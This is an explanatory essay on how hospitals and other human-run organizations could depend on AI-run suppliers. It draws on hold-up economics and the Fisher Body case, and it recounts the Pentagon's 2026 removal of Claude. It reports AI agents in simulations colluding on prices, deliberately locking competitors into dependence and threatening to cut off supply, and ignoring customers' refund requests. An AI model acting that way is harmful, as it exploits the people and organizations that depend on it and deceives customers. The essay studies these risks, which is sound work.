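# How human-run organizations depend on AI-run suppliers, energy and infrastructure

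## What does it mean to depend on an AI-run supplier?

An organization depends on a supplier when it needs what the supplier provides and would struggle to get it any other way. Economists and sociologists have long studied this relationship. It takes a new form if AI systems come to run the suppliers while people still run the organizations that buy from them.

Suppose a hospital's doctors and nurses make every clinical decision, its managers set the budget, and a board of local people can dismiss the managers. But its antibiotics and anaesthetics come from a manufacturer whose AI systems decide what to make, how much to make, and what to charge. AI systems also run the power company, the firm that delivers blood and linen every morning, and the developer that maintains the patient records. How much say do the people in the hospital still have over how it treats its patients?

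The hospital is a human-run organization, meaning that people make its operating decisions and can change them, whatever tools they use. It is still human-run if a radiologist uses an AI program to read scans, as long as a person can overrule the program. The drug manufacturer is an AI-run supplier, meaning that AI systems make its day-to-day operating decisions. Ownership does not affect this, so the manufacturer would still be AI-run if a pension fund held every share. A company that sells AI is a human-run supplier if people set its prices and choose its customers.

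### AI-run businesses in 2026

The AI-run businesses that exist so far are much smaller than a drug factory. Andon Labs, a startup in San Francisco, set up the best-known ones, beginning with vending machines. According to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), none of its agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) had made a meaningful profit, even though staff stepped in regularly, and the agents often put pleasing customers ahead of making money. Later, Wall Street Journal reporters talked one of the vending agents into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a more favorable view from the company's co-founder, Lukas Petersson, who was judging his own product. By June 2026 he was saying that a different machine,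 in the offices of the AI developer Anthropic, ran so well that it had become boring, and that people could hardly do better.

Shops and cafés have done worse. An agent called Luna started with $100,000 and a shop in San Francisco. By September 2026 it had $60,000 left, and sales fell far short of the cost of running the AI model. One clerk, quoted by Slashdot, said it was "almost like I'm running the store", but also called Luna a decent manager. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that in August Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after a reminder of a policy that Luna had written.

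The company's café in Stockholm opened in mid-April 2026. Within weeks it had taken more than $5,700 but had less than $5,000 left of a budget of over $21,000, much of it spent on setting up (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe*, 2026). Trade had not picked up by November, when the café was making fewer than ten sales on most days, and on many of those days the AI bill matched or exceeded the takings (Tuutti, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, 2026).

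A stricter trial began on November 30. Three leading models each started five online businesses, with $1,000 for each business and no human help, and ran them for 77 hours. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the rules, and Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists the results. The fifteen businesses made twelve sales in total, and each business lost between $18 and $503. The model with the smallest average loss sold nothing. Few human founders are in profit by their fourth day either, so the trial is better evidence of how the agents start a business than of whether they could eventually run one.

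The same kind of agent does well in simulation. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, where models run a simulated vending business for a year, GPT-6 Astra finishes with about $15,500 on average. Petersson's explanation for the gap is that AI performs better in simpler operations, and a café has baristas, contractors and city regulators. AI models also still struggle with general office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

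Buying a business that already has customers seems to work better than starting one. Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, describes a startup whose network of agents runs three small digital firms. The startup reports that since the purchase, monthly revenue has risen 127.7 percent at one firm and fallen 3 percent at another. The third is too new to judge. A human owner sets the direction and approves the most important decisions, so the firms are a borderline case. Being AI-run is a matter of degree, and a good test is whether the person approving decisions could realistically decide otherwise.

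Customers can easily do without any of these businesses. Someone who tires of ordering a soda from Luna by telephone can buy one down the street. The hospital's predicament is therefore still in the future, and nobody knows how far off it is. Petersson guesses that AI could replace the people in a vending company now, at something like Walmart in about two years, and in health care in about five. His company develops software for that purpose.

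### Dependence and leverage

The worse the hospital's outside option is, the more it depends on the drug manufacturer. The outside option is the best the hospital could do if the two stopped dealing with each other. It could get bandages from another wholesaler by the afternoon, but without an anaesthetic that only one plant makes, it might have to postpone operations.

The sociologist Richard Emerson put this into a general form in 1962, in an article called *Power-Dependence Relations*. In Emerson's account, one party depends on another more heavily the more it cares about goals that the other can help or hinder, and less heavily the more easily it can reach those goals elsewhere. Power is the amount of resistance that one party could overcome in the other. Emerson's principle is that the two quantities are equal:

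power of the supplier over the hospital = dependence of the hospital on the supplier

On this view, power belongs to a relationship. The same manufacturer can dominate a small rural hospital and defer to a national health service that buys half its output. Two parties can also each have a great deal of power over the other. Even the small hospital has some power over the manufacturer, to the extent that the manufacturer could not replace the revenue it gets from the hospital.

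One side has leverage when the other would lose more if they stopped doing business. Suppose a break would cost a hospital $3 million a year in cancelled operations and more expensive substitutes, and would cost the manufacturer that supplies it $50,000 in lost profit before it found other buyers. Both would rather continue, but the manufacturer can push for a price rise of several hundred thousand dollars with some confidence, because the hospital would still be better off paying. A supplier can even create this imbalance by waiting until the buyer has made an investment it can't recover elsewhere, a tactic economists call hold-up.

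Emerson also described what the weaker party can do about it. The hospital can change its treatments so that it needs the product less, find another source, join other hospitals to bargain as one buyer, or give the supplier something the supplier comes to value. In Emerson's examples, people often valued status or recognition, but it is far from obvious whether an AI-run firm would care about such things.

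### Authority on paper and control in practice

For a buyer, control is the practical ability to refuse terms, specify what the supplier delivers, check it, and leave. The hospital exercises control when it turns down a price rise, insists that the records software keep a readable copy on the hospital's own machines, tests a batch of antibiotics before using it, or moves to a different delivery firm. It can have some of these abilities without the others. A hospital with five competing software vendors can easily leave any of them, but may be unable to tell which has written safe code.

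An organization can keep its legal authority over a supplier and still lose control. A hospital's board signs the contracts, and a court will enforce them. The board may have every right to reject the power company's new tariff, but if no one else can keep the ventilators running, it will accept the tariff. A shop with no written contract, by contrast, has little authority over its wholesalers but plenty of control if a dozen of them are eager to supply it.

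A government can narrow the difference by law, for example by capping prices or forcing a manufacturer to license its process to a competitor. But government offices also need electricity and software, and if AI-run firms supply those, the regulator's bargaining position is similar to the hospital's.

### How dependence costs control

The mildest harm from depending on an AI-run supplier is having to accept worse terms. Suppose a hospital's power company raises its price and its software developer asks for a ten-year commitment. The hospital pays with money it had meant for nurses, and although it still makes its own decisions, it has fewer choices.

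Threatening a cutoff can influence more of a customer's decisions than the cutoff itself, because the supplier can attach any demand to the threat. The manufacturer might make deliveries conditional on the hospital dropping a plan to share a small drug plant with its neighbours. If the hospital gives in, the manufacturer never has to carry out the threat, and outsiders see only that the hospital changed its mind.

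Hidden defects in a supplier's product reduce the customer's control without any bargaining. If the records software contains a wrong dosing table, the doctors still make every decision, but they base some of them on false information. These defects can be accidental. Lichtenberg describes an Andon Labs agent that about 25 journalists flooded with orders before a conference. It lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when they were not, and then ordered everything the night before. The journalists got their goods in time. If the orders had been for drugs, the false entries would have mattered more than the last-minute ordering.

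Finally, a supplier may stop making the product because other customers pay more. The manufacturer finds a more profitable use for its reactors, gives the notice that the contract requires, and leaves the market. The hospital can offer a higher price, but the manufacturer has made no demands that the hospital could meet and may bear it no ill will.

The hospital needs different defences against these losses. A second supplier protects it against a price rise, but much less against a defect if both suppliers rely on the same AI model. Testing catches bad batches but doesn't help if nobody makes the drug any more.

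It also matters who, if anyone, is using the leverage. Human owners might use it through the AI management. In that case the hospital faces an ordinary powerful company, and can sue the owners, shame them or lobby for a law against them. Or the AI management might pursue aims that its owners did not choose and do not notice, and then the owners, like the customers, may have lost control. The hospital could also lose its supply of a cheap antibiotic without anyone intending it, if hundreds of AI-run firms each shifted a little capacity toward better-paying work. No one would then be in a position to restore the supply.

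### The gradual disempowerment argument

That last possibility is close to the centre of a broader argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which gives two reasons why economies and states serve people as well as they do. People steer these systems on purpose, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. The systems have also needed people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and so have had to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and willing. The paper argues that this need is a large part of the explanation, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

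The economic part of the argument is about wages. In the United States, consumer spending is around 70 percent of GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60 percent for over a century. People can reliably buy coffee because they have money, which most of them earn by doing useful work. If AI does that work instead, less money goes to workers. Unless governments redistribute on an unprecedented scale, households then have less to spend, and firms shift toward serving whoever has more money.

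Kulveit and colleagues describe a mild and a severe version. In the mild version, people live comfortably on investments or state payments while their influence over the economy shrinks. In the severe version, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and markets may stop supplying goods that take a lot of resources to make. Prices would rise first, and some necessities would later become impossible to get. Goods that mostly take thinking to produce could stay plentiful, because AI can do that work cheaply. The hospital might then have records software that improves every year but be unable to afford electricity.

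The paper describes a mechanism but doesn't measure how strong it is. People's share of spending can shrink while the amount they spend grows. If the economy grew twentyfold while their share fell from 70 percent to 7 percent, they would be spending twice as much as before. They would be fine for goods whose production can grow with the economy. The danger is with things whose supply grows slowly, such as land or good sites for power generation, because 7 percent of the spending on them secures roughly 7 percent of the supply. The risk to a hospital therefore depends largely on how much its necessities rely on such things and on how much income people keep. Kulveit and colleagues accept that share ownership or a basic income could sustain people for a time, but they worry that a state living on taxes from AI profits would have little reason to keep listening to its citizens.

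Someone more hopeful could answer that people do not need to run everything. As Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out, delegation alone does not amount to disempowerment, since people may keep effective decision rights, ways of replacing the systems, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. On this view the final services are the place to hold on to. If people run the hospitals, schools, councils and shops, then people decide what counts as good care or a good education, and the suppliers upstream have to meet those standards to make a sale. The hope is reasonable, but it rests on several premises:

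- The suppliers lose something they value when the hospital walks away.
- Another supplier, a substitute or a stockpile can fill the gap before patients come to harm.
- The staff can tell whether they have received what they ordered.
- People could make the essentials for themselves again, at a cost that the hospital or its government could bear.
- The hospital can remain human-run while its competitors hand their decisions to AI.

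Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to doubt that people could resume production or keep their organizations human-run. They expect firms that insist on close human oversight to lose ground to firms that do not. They also expect people to stop investing in skills once AI looks likely to take over the work. The pharmacists and engineers who could restart a drug plant might therefore become scarce before any AI system replaced them.

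## When can a supplier exploit a buyer who cannot easily leave?

A hospital may choose among five suppliers one year and find a few years later that it can't afford to leave the one it picked. The supplier can then demand better terms for itself, a practice known as hold-up. It doesn't have to deceive anyone, and it may not have planned to do this when it signed the contract.

### How hold-up works

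Suppose a hospital needs new software for its patient records. Several developers compete for the work, which keeps the price close to the cost of providing the service. The hospital signs with one and then spends money on things that are useful only with that developer's product. It converts its old records to the developer's format, connects the software to its scanners and laboratory machines, and trains its staff.

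The contract sets a price, but no contract can cover everything. Three years later, a new law gives patients the right to read their records on their phones. The contract doesn't cover phone access, so the two sides have to negotiate again. The hospital is now in a much weaker position, because switching to another developer would mean paying for the conversion, the connections and the training all over again.

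Asset specificity is the degree to which an investment loses value outside one trading relationship. Benjamin Klein's *Asset specificity and holdups* describes several forms, most of them from a list by Oliver Williamson. Nurses' skill with one program's screens is specific to that program, and a power line to the generator next door is specific to its location. Even a factory with ordinary machines can be specific if its owner built it to serve one large customer, because nobody else could take all the output at short notice.

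The quasi-rent is the part of an investment's return that would disappear if the relationship ended, and so it is what the supplier can try to take. Say the hospital pays $6 million a year and plans to replace the whole system in four years anyway. A rival would also charge $6 million, but switching would cost $8 million. Ignoring interest, the most the present supplier can charge is:

rival's price + switching cost ÷ years remaining = $6 million + $8 million ÷ 4 = $8 million a year

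The hospital loses less by staying at any price below $8 million. The quasi-rent at risk is therefore $2 million a year. The supplier may not get all of it, since it would lose a customer if the talks failed. Theoretical models often assume that the supplier gets half, as Klein notes, and the price would then be $7 million.

The hospital could also plan to keep the rival's system for eight years, which would spread the cost of switching to $1 million a year. But once the hospital had moved, the rival could raise its own price in the same way, so the hospital would need good reason to expect the $6 million price to last before relying on it.

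A second compatible supplier can greatly reduce what the present one can charge. Suppose the hospital had required a records format that any developer can read, and a second developer already ran the records for its outpatient clinics. Moving the rest might then cost $800,000, or $200,000 a year over four years, and the present supplier could charge no more than $6.2 million a year. The arrangement would be worth having as long as it cost less than $1.8 million a year, even if the hospital never moved another record.

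If developers expect to collect an extra $8 million later, they may bid low at the start to win the business, which offsets part of what the hospital will pay later. Or the hospital may see the danger and invest less, perhaps by leaving its scanners unconnected. Richard Brooks writes in *The holdup game* that economists generally use "the hold-up problem" to mean this underinvestment. It can worsen patients' care even if no supplier ever raises a price.

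### Fisher Body and General Motors

Economists still disagree about whether the standard example of hold-up, General Motors' dealings with Fisher Body, actually involved hold-up. Around 1919, American drivers were starting to want cars with closed bodies, and Fisher, a company run by six brothers, was the largest maker of these bodies. GM agreed to buy nearly all its closed bodies from Fisher for ten years, at cost plus 17.6 percent. GM also bought 60 percent of Fisher's shares, but it had to place them in a trust that could vote only unanimously, which left the brothers in charge for five years. In 1926 GM bought the remaining 40 percent.

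Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian explained GM's purchase of Fisher in a 1978 article as an escape from hold-up. Fisher had to invest in equipment to make GM's bodies, so the contract tied GM to Fisher to stop it from demanding a lower price once Fisher had spent the money. In their account, this left GM exposed when demand for closed cars rose sharply, because GM could not go elsewhere and Fisher refused to put its plants next to GM's, where they would have been more efficient. In later articles, Klein added that Fisher used more labour than it needed because it earned 17.6 percent on every wasted dollar.

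Ronald Coase (2000), in *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors*, argued that none of this happened. Coase and his research assistant, Richard Brooks, found that Fisher had opened body plants near GM's in Pontiac, St. Louis, Flint, Lansing and several other cities in 1922 and 1923. The court testimony that Klein relied on, from GM's head Alfred Sloan, was about a dispute over who should pay for the plants. Coase also thought it ludicrous that GM would have kept promoting the Fisher brothers to its most senior posts while they were cheating it.

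Coase also had a counterexample. A. O. Smith, a Milwaukee firm, made car frames for GM, and much of its equipment was useful only for GM's cars. The two companies worked together well for decades without merging.

In *Creating Holdup through Vertical Integration* (2000), Robert Freeland found different motives in the company records. GM wanted the brothers' knowledge of making car bodies, feared they would leave, and needed to finance new plants. Freeland argues that the hold-up came afterwards, when the brothers were GM employees and GM depended on them personally. Brooks recounts that when the brothers threatened to leave together in 1934, William du Pont called it "almost a hold up".

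In reply, Klein (2000), in *Fisher–General Motors and the Nature of the Firm*, accepted that Fisher had generally built near GM at first, and counted 12 of the 14 plants that Fisher built or bought up to 1924 as close to GM's. Klein now placed the hold-up in 1925 and 1926, when Fisher refused to build a plant beside GM's Buick works in Flint. By then demand had shifted to closed cars, which rose from 17 percent of industry sales in 1920 to 72 percent in 1926, according to Andreas Roider's *Fisher Body revisited* (2006), and GM ran so short of bodies that it had to cut production. Coase called the Flint affair a normal business dispute. Fisher had other customers to supply from Detroit, and some of its shareholders had no stake in GM.

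Klein later moved the hold-up again, to 1922. In this version, GM paid for half of the new plants it wanted beside its own, while the price formula still gave Fisher a margin meant to cover the cost of building them. The new date is hard to reconcile with Klein's statement in 2000 that the contract had worked well until 1924. Brooks also points out that the contract had no term on who should pay for such plants, and that GM was free to buy elsewhere or build its own plants if Fisher could not or would not meet its orders.

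Everyone now agrees that Fisher did not put its plants in the wrong places. The reasoning behind hold-up still holds because it never depended on this one case, and Klein can point to many studies which find that firms are more likely to merge with a supplier when their investments are specific to each other. As Brooks says, it is still unclear how often hold-up is the reason for these mergers. The Fisher case is weak evidence that suppliers commonly exploit their customers, but better evidence that a sudden rise in demand can expose a gap in a contract that neither side noticed when they signed it.

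### Contracts, ownership and a second supplier

A long contract can fix the price for as long as the hospital expects to need the service. Brooks lists further protections in the 1919 contract: a promise to charge GM no more than other customers, binding arbitration over costs, and a right to buy elsewhere if Fisher's price was well above the market average. A hospital could ask for the same terms, but if nobody else makes the product, the right to buy elsewhere is useless and there is no market average to compare prices with.

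Businessmen told Coase in the 1930s about another method, in which the customer buys the specialized equipment, even if it stands in the supplier's factory. GM did this with the tools and dies for its car bodies. A hospital could do the equivalent by owning its data, the code that connects its machines, and the documentation for both, so that a new developer could build on them.

A long contract can also make a buyer easier to exploit. GM promised to buy only from Fisher and so gave up its main threat, which was to buy elsewhere. In Klein's account, this allowed Fisher to hold GM up. A hospital that signs a ten-year exclusive contract to get a lower price takes the same risk.

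Vertical integration, in which the buyer and the supplier become one firm, removes the need for a supply contract. Economists explain its effect in different ways. Williamson emphasizes authority. Courts will hear disputes between companies but generally not between divisions of the same company, so management's decision is final. Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore argue that ownership matters because the owner of an asset decides how to use it in situations the contract doesn't cover. This strengthens the owner's position in later bargaining and so gives the owner more reason to invest.

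Roider uses a formal model to apply the Grossman, Hart and Moore theory to Fisher Body. At first, keeping the firms separate made sense because it gave Fisher the stronger incentive to invest. When demand rose, GM stood to gain much more from Fisher's plants and could have bargained for more of Fisher's return on them. It then became better for GM to own the plants and pay for them itself.

Owning a supplier also has drawbacks. Under full GM ownership, the Fisher brothers would have less to gain from running the business well, which Klein suggests is why the two firms did not merge in 1919. Freeland's account also shows that a company can buy a factory but not the people who know how to run it. That might not apply to an AI-run supplier. If a hospital bought its software developer together with the AI model that ran it, the hospital would own the know-how too. If the developer only rented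 the model, the hospital would own the firm but not the model that managed it. Both possibilities are inference, and few hospitals could afford to buy a supplier as large as their power company.

Using two suppliers, or dual sourcing, is often cheaper than using one. It lowers the switching cost directly, as in the records example, and it works even when the contract has gaps. But the second supplier has to be able to take over the whole job. If it can serve only the outpatient clinics, the main supplier can still exploit the hospital on the rest. The buyer also loses some bulk discounts and pays twice for training and connections.

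### Reputation and the self-enforcing range

Plenty of suppliers could hold up their customers and don't. Coase's explanation is that a firm usually has to think about its future business. Klein agrees up to a point. In a 1996 article, Klein used the term "self-enforcing range" for the conditions in which both sides keep to their understanding because breaking it would cost them more than they would gain. For the supplier, this means:

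gain from hold-up < future profit lost as a result

In the hospital's case, the supplier could gain up to $8 million over four years by raising the price. Suppose it would then lose a renewal worth $5 million in profit, and another $5 million from hospitals that heard about the increase and went elsewhere. It would be at least $2 million worse off, so it leaves the price alone. Now suppose the hospital takes over two smaller ones and connects them to the same software, which raises its switching cost to $12 million. If the supplier's losses would still be $10 million, hold-up is now profitable by up to $2 million, even though the supplier's character hasn't changed.

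Contract terms can widen the range of conditions under which the supplier behaves well. If a clause limits price rises to $1 million a year, the supplier can gain only $4 million from exploiting the hospital, so it will behave well even after the hospital has expanded. The contract doesn't have to cover everything, as long as it keeps the gain from exploitation below the value of the supplier's reputation.

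Reputation gives much less protection to a hospital that has no other supplier. A supplier that exploits its customers risks losing their business only if they can buy elsewhere. If one company makes all the anaesthetic, every hospital in the country may know that the company exploits its customers and still have to buy from it.

When hold-up happens, Klein expects the two sides to settle fairly quickly, since a deal saves both of them the cost of a breakdown. On that view, the hospital loses money but the economy as a whole may lose little, because most of that money goes to the supplier.

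### Hold-up by an AI-run supplier

The most direct evidence on how AI systems behave in this situation comes from an experiment by Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents*, in which two leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, traded with each other. The seller could spend $8,000 to adapt a piece of equipment to the buyer's needs, which raised its value to the buyer from $10,000 to $22,000. Nobody else would want the adapted equipment. In this game the buyer can exploit the seller, by naming a very low price after the seller has paid for the work.

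The experiment used contracts that Eva Hoppe and Patrick Schmitz had earlier tested on people. An option is a right to buy at a set price. The table shows how often the seller invested.

| Contract | People | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| None; the buyer names a price afterwards | 41.5% | 0% |
| Sale at a fixed $15,000 | 23.4% | 0% |
| Option to buy at $15,000, with no other offers allowed | 90.9% | 100% |
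| Option to buy at $15,000, or make a new offer | 67.2% | 0% |

People invested more under the last contract, although in theory it protects nobody because the buyer can ignore the option and offer almost nothing. Hoppe and Schmitz think the agreed price shaped what each side felt entitled to. The AI agents showed no sign of this. When asked what they would pay for an adapted unit worth $22,000, the AI buyers offered at most $1,000. Removing the instruction to maximize profit did not change whether the sellers invested.

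Yao and colleagues also ran a test closer to the hospital's position, with the models as buyers who could invest and a pricing program as the seller. Both models invested the best possible amount when they set the price themselves, and nothing when the program set it. The results of the games suggest that contracts with AI-run firms should rely more on enforceable terms than on a shared sense of fairness. But every game was a single encounter, with no reputation to protect, so the results can't show how a supplier would treat a customer of twenty years.

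The hold-up argument assumes that suppliers compete for the contract, but that competition may be weaker than it looks if they make decisions in the same way. Five developers that use the same AI model might respond to a hospital's request in much the same way without communicating. This is an inference, but there is some evidence that AI agents coordinate prices. *'Artificial stupidity' made AI trading bots spontaneously form cartels when left unsupervised* (Rogelberg, 2025) describes a Wharton study in which trading agents fixed prices in simulated markets. Such deals can be fragile. In a simulated vending contest covered by Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors and soon sold below it.

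A supplier might also encourage a customer to make specific investments to exploit them later. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, the model Claude Fable 5 planned to sell wholesale to a competitor and wrote of "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". An early version of another model, Claude Mythos Preview, made a competitor dependent on it for stock and then threatened to cut off the supply to dictate the competitor's prices, according to *Andon Labs*, a web page that summarizes the company's tests. The models arrived at hold-up by themselves, although the instructions in the second test said that only the most profitable agents would continue operating, and no real business was at stake.

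AI could make contracts more complete. If drafting costs almost nothing, the hospital and its supplier can agree in advance how to handle hundreds of events that lawyers would not have had time for, including new laws about phones. But AI would also help the supplier find the gaps that remain. It is hard to guess which effect would be larger, and it probably depends on whether the hospital has an equally good system reading the contract.

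Renegotiation would probably become faster and more frequent, though this too is an inference. Today, a supplier has to pay people to reopen a contract, so it may not bother over a few thousand dollars. An AI-run supplier could reconsider every customer's price each night, which would put at risk quasi-rents that are now too small to pursue.

Better information about each buyer could matter more than speed. Suppose the records supplier can't tell whether switching would cost a hospital $4 million or $12 million, and thinks both equally likely. Over four years, that is $1 million or $3 million a year. The supplier currently charges each hospital $6 million a year and makes a profit of $1.5 million. If it charges just under $7 million, every hospital stays and it makes about $2.5 million from each. If it charges just under $9 million, half of them leave and its profit averages about $2.25 million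 across all the original hospitals, so it chooses the lower price. A supplier that knew each hospital's switching cost would charge about $7 million to those that could leave easily and about $9 million to the others. The most dependent hospitals would then pay an extra $2 million a year. An AI system that runs a hospital's records could estimate the switching cost from the number of connected machines and trained staff, although no one has shown that any supplier does this.

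Hospitals could also use AI, both to bargain and to convert their records more cheaply, which would lower the switching cost. But a hospital that saved money on its negotiating software could lose much more in the negotiation. When Yao and colleagues let two smaller models name the price, both gave away money that Opus 5.5 and Sol would have kept. GPT-5.6 Luna lost $88,900 on average out of a possible $137,000, mostly by offering far more than the seller would have accepted.

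Reputation restrains a supplier only if the supplier expects to lose something by behaving badly. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that in another Andon Labs simulation, Claude Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds over six runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that it could save money by ignoring refund emails because there was no clear penalty. An agent like that might treat customers well only where they can share their experiences and leave.

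A supplier's good record is also less useful to customers if its decision-maker can change overnight, whereas human firms rarely replace all their managers at once. In *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Andon Labs found none of the deceptive or power-seeking tactics it had seen in earlier Claude models, although Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, but less often than they had. The company saw the tactics again when it tested Fable 5. A hospital might trust a supplier because of ten good years and then find that a software update has replaced whatever made those years good.

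If many suppliers run on the same AI model, a hospital can't punish one very effectively by switching to another, because the new supplier would act the same way. But one supplier's misconduct would also warn the customers of all the others, and the model's developer could lose business across a whole industry. That would give the developer a strong reason to prevent hold-up, provided hospitals can tell each other what they were charged. A supplier that expected this could add a confidentiality clause to its contracts to stop hospitals from sharing prices.

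## How hard is it to replace an AI supplier today?

In 2026 the US Defense Department stopped using an AI model that it had built into its classified systems, after a dispute with the supplier, Anthropic, over what the military could do with it. Removing the model took about seven months. The episode is evidence of how long a powerful buyer needs to replace one AI product with another. It is poor evidence of how an AI-run supplier would bargain, because people run both Anthropic and the companies that took its place.

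### "Any lawful use"

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a top-secret clearance, and in July 2025 signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Other contractors built Claude into their own products. Until shortly before the dispute, Claude was the only AI system that could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to Tiron's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

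Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but they banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these bans and could not see what the military asked the model to do. In late 2025 the Defense Department demanded a clause allowing "all lawful uses", and in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two bans.

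On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, the department would label it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of military work. Hegseth also raised the possibility of declaring Anthropic essential to national security and forcing it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and gave the military six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The department formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on March 3, and on March 5 its chief information officer gave the department's offices 180 days to remove Claude.

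The Pentagon's main argument was that it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command", according to a statement quoted in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026). Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, wrote in a memo that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation, and that the company had suggested officials call it for permission whenever they needed an exception to the limits.

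Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered that the limits covered broad kinds of use and left operational decisions to the military. He believed that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible. The company also said it did not object to the operation its executive had asked about.

### Two courts, two answers

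Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company challenged the designations in two courts. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California struck down one designation, along with the president's order and the ban on contractors. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it. The evidence also showed that Anthropic could not reach, alter or shut down a copy of Claude once the military had it. To change the model, Anthropic has to train a new one, and the department and its cloud providers test each new model before anyone uses it. Michael's conduct also counted against the memo, because the day after the designation he had emailed Amodei a draft contract and written, "I think we are very close here."

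The D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one on September 25. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority reasoned that even without a kill switch, Anthropic decides through training how each new version of Claude behaves, and that the department will need new versions because it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber." The law covers the risk that anyone might manipulate a product so that it fails, and the majority held that good intentions make no difference. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of overly constrained models "shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail, as quoted in Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

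Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Because the statute lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", Henderson read it as covering only deceptive and subversive acts, but Anthropic had enforced its restrictions openly. Henderson also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The judges disagreed about the law, but they also considered different copies of the model. Lin looked at the one the military already had, and the D.C. Circuit majority looked at the ones the military would need next. A buyer can avoid sudden changes by keeping a fixed copy, but it falls behind as other models improve. To get the improvements, it has to trust the developer or be able to test each new version, and it is far from clear that testing would catch a subtle change. Buyers face this problem with every AI vendor. The government conceded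 in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its lawyer in the D.C. Circuit, Sharon Swingle, emphasized trust instead, and spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The department still has to trust a developer after changing vendors, though it chose one it trusted more.

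Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would agree to a rehearing. For now, only one of the two designations stands. Even if Anthropic won completely, the Pentagon would not have to buy Claude again, since Lin too accepted that the department may choose its own vendors.

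### Seven months to remove a chatbot

Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* quotes a source close to Palantir, the defence company that hosted Claude on military networks, who said it is "simple to swap out the models and to install new ones." The surrounding work was harder. Engineers had to disconnect Claude from each system separately, and every replacement needed security reviews and approvals before it could run on a classified network. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, said that even installing Microsoft Office there takes many months.

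Staff also had to change their habits, and those who had built the most elaborate ways of working around Claude had the most to lose. Each model makes its own kinds of mistakes, and people who had used Claude for months knew which answers to double-check. Kahn worried that they would keep looking for Claude's errors and miss the new model's.

OpenAI signed a deal to supply the classified networks within hours of the February order. But Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reports that in June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements. In July the Air Force's research laboratory told its contractors to search their systems for Anthropic products and remove them by September 1, according to TechNews 科技新報's *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026). Some buyers evidently did not know all the places Claude was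 running, because it came inside other companies' software.

Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved off Anthropic by September 10, including all of the Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for sorting and analysing intelligence (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The BBC reported on October 5 that the department had stopped using Claude. The department had planned to finish by the end of August but found the model in too many systems (정, 2026, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*).

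Civilian agencies were much faster. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude on the day of the president's order, and the Treasury removed Anthropic's models within about a week. But switching off a tool is easier than replacing it, and the court record contains little about how much work these agencies lost.

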